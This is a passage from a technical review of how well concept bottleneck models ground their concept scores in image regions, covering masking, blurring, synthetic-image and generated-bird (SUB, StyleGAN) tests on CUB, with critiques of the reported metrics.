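On CUB, they blacked out the area around a body part, up to a radius of 30% of the image width, but only those pixels that were closer to that part than to any other. They then measured how much the concept scores changed. For concept $j$ and photograph $x$, the change is

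$$\big|\,g_j(\text{masked } x) - g_j(x)\,\big|$$

and they average it over all concepts. In the relevant version, the mask covers the concept's own part. In the irrelevant version, it covers a different part. A grounded model should have a large value for the first and a value near zero for the second.

| Model | Average change, own part hidden | Average change, other part hidden |
|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
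| Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |

Hiding the tail changed the CBM's tail scores only slightly more than hiding something else did. Raman and colleagues conclude that the network infers the tail's colour from the head and body. In a further test on tails, they let the mask cover neighbouring parts too. Predictions that had been confident changed little, even when the mask's radius was 30% of the image width and it covered up to 28% of the picture.

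The paper describes the changes as a loss of accuracy of at most 15%, which makes the first column sound worse than it is. The numbers are changes in scores, averaged over both present and absent concepts, and only about a fifth of CUB's class-level labels are "present". A perfect detector's scores would fall from 1 to 0 when the part disappeared and stay at 0 for absent concepts, so its average change would be only about 0.2. The CBM's 0.113 is more than half of that. The 0.107 beside it is the problem, because a perfect detector would have 0 there.

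For the same reason, it is odd that Raman and colleagues recommend CEMs and ProbCBMs as more likely to respect locality. On CUB, these models responded less to hiding the wrong part, but also less to hiding the right one. Low values in both columns don't show locality, because a score that ignored the photograph would have 0 in both.

*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon and colleagues, 2025) includes another removal test, this time on label-free CBMs. According to Saralajew and colleagues, it found that the scores of earlier label-free CBMs kept 87–90% of their value when the concept's region was deleted from the image. The paper introduces a CBM designed to tie each score to the right region, using concepts written by GPT-4o that each combine a part with a property.

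That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what the score would be if the concept were absent. Suppose a model gives 0.25 to birds with a yellow belly and 0.22 to birds without one. Deleting the belly could lower the score from 0.25 to 0.22. The score would then keep 88% of its value, even though it would be the same as for a bird without a yellow belly. Raman and colleagues' comparison with other parts is more informative, and the label-free CBM made almost no distinction between parts there either.

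### A species prediction that changes while the scores stay put

Saralajew and colleagues blurred parts instead of blacking them out. They restricted the test to concepts that were present, and they compared blurring the concept's own part with blurring a random area and an unrelated part. They ran it on the BagNet and on a CEM, both trained with class-level labels:

| | BagNet | CEM |
|---|---|---|
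| Range of the scores | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Photograph–concept pairs tested | 69,228 | 25,994 |
| Fall in score, own part blurred | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| Fall beyond that from a random blur | 0.355 | 0.017 |
| Fall beyond that from blurring an unrelated part | 0.153 | 0.003 |
| Species predictions that changed | 29.1% | 19.4% |

Blurring the part a concept describes lowered the CEM's score for that concept by 0.034 on average, and blurring an unrelated part lowered it by 0.031. The CEM's predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, even though the displayed scores barely changed.

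This is possible because a CEM predicts the species from its vectors, which can change while the scores stay the same. The 19.4% shows that the scores don't fully account for the decision. But it isn't enough to show that the blurred part supplied evidence for its own concept, because blurring any region that helps identify the species could have the same effect.

Saralajew and colleagues compare each model only with itself, because the results for the BagNet and the CEM are not directly comparable. The BagNet's response in the table is about thirteen times the CEM's, but its scores have twice the range, and the two models were tested on different sets of pairs. They also have different image networks, and only the BagNet received photographs cropped around the bird.

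Probabilities also hardly change near 0 and 1. If the evidence for a concept, measured as a logit, halves from 8 to 4, the probability falls only from 0.9997 to 0.982. Part of the CEM's flat response could therefore come from scores that started very close to 1. Comparing logits would show whether it does.

The BagNet's species output was never trained, so the 29.1% means little. Its concept scores responded to blurring, but mostly when the head was blurred. The score fell by 0.755 when the concept's own part was on the head, compared with 0.135 for other parts. This agrees with the localisation test.

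### Is a damaged photograph a fair test?

A network that has never seen a bird with a black disc over its tail may respond to the disc itself rather than to the missing tail. Hiding an unrelated part is a reasonable control, since a disc on the wing is about as unusual as one on the tail. If the disc alone changed the scores, it would change them in both cases, which may explain why the CBM's two values are similar. It would not explain why hiding the relevant part had so little additional effect.

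The colour of the mask matters because most of CUB's 112 concepts are colours. If a black disc covers a white wing, a network might reasonably raise its score for "black wing". Raman and colleagues repeated their test using a mask in the average colour of the training images and again found no difference between masking the right part and masking the wrong one.

Blurring has the opposite weakness. A blurred yellow belly is still yellow, so the score for "yellow belly" can rightly stay high, while scores for patterns and shapes would fall more because blurring destroys them. This could account for some of the difference between the BagNet's responses to heads and to other parts, since the head has fine detail and the belly is often one plain colour. Blurring is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though, because the localisation test supports the same conclusion without relying on damage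 to the image.

When a part is hidden, the correct score depends on what the score is supposed to mean. A score for the tail's probable colour should stay high, while a score for what is visible should fall. Training on class-level labels teaches the first behaviour, and Raman and colleagues mention photographs with hidden tails as a possible reason for their results. A score that doesn't change when the part is hidden therefore shows that the model doesn't need to see the part, but the model was trained to behave this way.

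### Changing one shape in a synthetic image

Changing a property avoids most of these difficulties, because the result is still a normal image. In dSprites, this can be done by comparing pairs of images that differ in a single factor. A grounded "heart" score should change with the shape and stay the same when any other factor changes. Both checks are necessary, because a score that never changes passes the second and a score that changes at random may pass the first.

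The experimenter can report separately how much a concept score changes when each factor changes. Suppose that replacing hearts with squares lowers the "heart" score by 0.6 on average, while shrinking the hearts lowers it by 0.3. The score then follows size as well as shape. The test is most useful for a network trained on a biased selection of images, since size is of little help to a network trained on the full grid.

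Raman and colleagues found with their own synthetic images that a concept's score may depend on pixels outside its region even when the network has little reason to use them. Each image had up to eight positions, with a triangle or a square at each. The shape at one position gave no clue to the shape at another, and the trained networks recognised all of them perfectly. The researchers then let an optimiser change any pixels outside one shape's region to move that shape's score as far as possible.

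On a scale from 0 to 1, the score moved by at least 0.4 on average in every network tested, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. Adding layers increased the effect even when the number of parameters stayed the same. Stopping the training early or penalising large weights reduced the effect somewhat but also lowered accuracy.

An optimiser looks for the worst possible change, and the resulting image may look like nothing a person would draw. Raman and colleagues therefore also compared unaltered images in which one concept had the same value and the others differed, and took the largest difference in that concept's score. For images with eight shapes, it was only 0.06 once the training data included half of the possible combinations. So concept scores can be steady across ordinary images and still be easy to disturb with altered ones. The 0.06 is more relevant for somebody who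 wants to know what a score means on ordinary images.

Training on more combinations of concepts also made the scores steadier on CUB, where the corresponding difference fell to 0.14. But with class-level labels, CUB has at most 200 combinations, one for each species.

### Making a blue jay with a yellow crown

CUB has no pairs of photographs that differ in only one attribute, so Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) generated images of birds with one attribute replaced. Their dataset, SUB, contains 38,400 images of 33 CUB species, with 50 images for each of 768 combinations of a species and a new attribute.

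Bader and colleagues used FLUX, a diffusion model that turns a written description into an image. It starts with random noise, predicts at each step which part of the image is noise, and removes a little of it. FLUX draws blue jays well, but when prompted for a blue jay with a yellow crown, it tends to draw an ordinary blue jay with a blue crown.

To get around this, Bader and colleagues generate two images together, starting from the same noise. The first description asks for a blue jay with a yellow crown, and the second for any bird with a yellow crown, which FLUX finds easy. At each step, FLUX predicts the noise for both images. Where the two predictions $\epsilon^{(1)}$ and $\epsilon^{(2)}$ are similar, both images use the average. Elsewhere, each keeps its own:

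$$\epsilon_i = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\epsilon_i^{(1)} + \epsilon_i^{(2)}\big) & \text{if the difference at } i \text{ is among the smallest share } \eta \\ \epsilon_i^{(1)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The share $\eta$ starts at 1, so the two images are identical at first, and then falls to 0:

$$\eta(t) = \left(\frac{t - t_{\min}}{t_{\max} - t_{\min}}\right)^{10}$$

Here $t$ decreases as the noise disappears. For colours, Bader and colleagues set $t_{\max}$ to 0.9 and $t_{\min}$ to 0.2. At $t = 0.8$ the images still share 21% of their elements, and at $t = 0.55$ only 0.1%. So the second bird influences the early steps but has almost no effect on the details. At the end, they discard the second bird and keep the blue jay.

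Beak shapes and feather patterns needed more explanation, so the second description for each names a species that has the attribute, such as the song sparrow for a cone-shaped beak.

### How Bader and colleagues checked the images

The checks removed most of what the method produced:

1. They generated 20 ordinary images of every CUB species and kept the 33 species that a classifier trained on CUB recognised every time.
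2. They kept 45 attributes that InternVL, a model that answers questions about images, could identify in CUB photographs with at least 90% accuracy.
3. They generated 500 images for each combination and had InternVL name the attribute. They kept the 50 correct images in which it was most confident, and dropped the combination if there were fewer than 50.
4. People looked at 40 images for each attribute. Bader and colleagues dropped attributes that fell short of 90% and combinations in which the bird had changed too much in other ways. This left 32 attributes.

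For the 17 attributes that are also among the usual 112 concepts, people judged 98.9% of SUB's labels correct. In CUB, workers' answers confirmed only 57.5% of the labels when the species was supposed to have the attribute. This comparison is biased in SUB's favor, because its judges only had to confirm a named attribute, while CUB's workers had to choose from a list. But when other volunteers chose from a list for SUB's images, they picked the new attribute 94.0% of the time. So the new attribute is clearly visible in nearly all of the images.

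### What the models reported

Bader and colleagues measured how often a model reported the new attribute and how often it correctly stopped reporting the old one. The table also gives the average of the two and the concept accuracy on CUB's own test photographs:

| Model | Labels used in training | New attribute reported | Old attribute not reported | Average | Accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
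| CBM, independent | Class-level | 40.8% | 51.6% | 46.2% | 96.7% |
| CBM, joint | Class-level | 34.3% | 54.0% | 44.2% | 96.9% |
| CEM | Class-level | 45.7% | 87.2% | 66.5% | 81.3% |
| One network per concept | Class-level | 0.4% | 100.0% | 50.2% | 79.4% |
| CBM, independent | Per-image | 32.8% | 73.6% | 53.2% | 85.3% |
| CBM, joint | Per-image | 27.1% | 67.1% | 47.1% | 86.0% |
| People | – | 94.0% | 96.8% | 95.4% | 82.5% |

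The independent CBM predicted almost 97% of the concepts correctly on CUB, but it missed the new attribute in most of SUB's images and still predicted the old one in nearly half of them. Models trained on soft labels, which record how certain the workers were, did worse, predicting the new attribute at most 12.9% of the time.

Bader and colleagues emphasise that every model reported the new attribute less often than a coin toss would. That is a poor standard, because a model may have a high threshold for reporting any attribute as present. In the extreme case, the model with one network per concept reported almost nothing, so it scored perfectly on the old attribute and nearly zero on the new one. The average of the two columns is 50% both for a coin toss and for a model that never reports an attribute. By that measure, the CEM did better than chance.

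However, the CEM's concept accuracy on CUB was only 81.3%, about what a model would get by always predicting "absent", and far below the 95% that Saralajew and colleagues' CEM reached with the same kind of labels. Its lead over the CBMs may therefore not hold for CEMs in general.

Bader and colleagues take the results as strong evidence that the models infer concepts from the species. In their opening example, a CBM shown a blue jay with a yellow crown outputs exactly the list of concepts for an ordinary blue jay. If models always did this, they would never output the new attribute and would always output the old one. Both columns would then be 0%, which is far from the CBMs' actual results.

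The models may have classified the altered bird as a third species with a yellow crown and output that species' list of concepts. Or they may have detected the crown in some images and not in others. Checking the other concepts could distinguish these explanations. A model that detects the new crown should change only its answers about the crown, whereas one that switches to another species' list would change many answers, since two CUB species differ in about 30 of the 112 concepts on average.

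Six vision-language models, which learned from images and captions rather than from CUB's labels, also struggled. They had to choose one attribute from each group and found the new one in 39–47% of images, compared with 92.4% for people and 9.3% for random guessing. The models chose the old attribute in 18–27% of images, two to three times as often as guessing would. A bird's usual appearance seems to influence them too, even though nobody trained them to give every member of a species the same attributes.

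### The model or the generated images?

A network trained on photographs might fail on SUB simply because the images are artificial. One quality check is evidence against this. A classifier trained on CUB recognised all 20 of the ordinary generated images for each of the 33 species, so being generated by FLUX does not in itself make an image unrecognisable to such a network. But Bader and colleagues chose these species because the classifier recognised all their images, and recognising a species is a different task from detecting a crown colour.

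A more direct control would be to measure concept accuracy on generated birds with no attribute replaced. If a CBM finds the blue crown on a generated blue jay but misses the yellow crown on an altered one, the replacement caused the error. If it misses the blue crown too, the cause is the generated images themselves.

The filtering should make the test easier, because InternVL kept the images in which it detected the new attribute most clearly. But tying a blue jay to another bird may also change its posture or the shade of its back, which could make the test harder. The human judges may have missed such changes, and they checked only a sample of the images.

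Even if the images are flawless, a network that fails on them may still be basing its score on the crown. It may have learned what yellow crowns look like from a few species whose whole heads are yellow, and so fail to recognise a small yellow cap between blue feathers. More varied training images could fix this failure to generalise, but a score based on the shape of the beak would need a different fix. SUB alone can't distinguish the two problems, though combining it with a localisation test could.

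SUB therefore gives good evidence that accuracy on CUB doesn't carry over to new combinations of attributes. It gives weaker evidence about the reason.

### Small changes to generated birds

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) also changed generated birds in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, but mainly measured whether the predicted species stayed the same. They adapted the image generator StyleGAN to CUB and added a layer in which 15 concepts each have a "present" and an "absent" value. For a semantic change, they swapped a concept's two values, which should add the concept to the image or remove it. For a geometric change, they added a little noise to the generator's input code, which alters the image gradually without targeting any concept.

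They compared an ordinary ResNet50 classifier with a post-hoc CBM built on the same network, and used only images on which the two agreed at the start:

| Change to the image | Ordinary network changes its answer | CBM changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of size 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Noise of size 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| 1 concept swapped | 42.7% | 45.0% |
| 5 concepts swapped | 77.7% | 80.1% |
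| 10 concepts swapped | 90.0% | 90.4% |

In this experiment, the CBM changed its answers slightly more often than an ordinary network in every comparison, although only the difference for five swapped concepts was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. One might have hoped for the opposite, since a CBM could ignore changes that don't affect its concepts. On RIVAL-10, a dataset with ten easily distinguished classes, both models hardly ever changed their answers under the same amounts of noise. The high numbers for CUB are therefore due in large part to the similarity of its 200 species.

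A changed answer isn't necessarily an error. A bird whose crown turns from black to brown may now look more like another species, and a grounded CBM should respond to that. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also found that the total change in the CBM's concept scores tracked changes in its answers better than the number of altered concepts did. But the total doesn't show whether the score for crown colour moved when the crown changed. Their method could test this by swapping one concept at a time and recording its score alongside the other 14 scores. The result would still depend on the generator, which may change the wing along with the crown. They warn that real photographs may give different results.

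### A real input with the wrong name

Raman and colleagues describe scores that rely on the wrong region as a failure of faithfulness. Whether they are right depends on how one interprets the explanation. If a CBM computes its "brown tail" score from the bird's head, and this score raises the probability of a song sparrow, the explanation is faithful as a report of which score the model used.

The model did not find a brown tail in the photograph, but readers will think it did because the score is labeled "brown tail." An accurate label would be "has the kind of head that goes with a brown tail," though few people would want that in an explanation.

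Better names would not help the CEM in the blurring test, because its scores failed even as a report of what the model used.

Raman and colleagues also prove that a concept can be predicted well without any evidence of its own. Suppose that a model knows $s$ other facts about the bird, that each is true of at least a share $\beta$ of birds, and that each, when true, settles the concept with an error of at most $\alpha$. Then some rule based only on those facts has an error of at most

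$$\alpha + (1 - \beta)^s$$

With ten facts, $\beta = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the bound is 0.05 + 0.03, or about 8%, so a model could name the tail colour correctly in about 92% of photographs without using the tail. The second term is the chance that none of the ten facts is true, calculated on the assumption that they occur independently. CUB's attributes don't, so the exact figure doesn't apply to birds. A model can still predict an attribute from the others, though, and this is easier when attributes occur together.

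A concept score that reflects the species' usual tail, rather than the tail in the photograph, may sort typical photographs as well as a grounded score does, and may do better when a branch hides the tail. But it goes wrong on young birds, hybrids and birds with unusual tails, which are the birds whose explanations people would most want to read.
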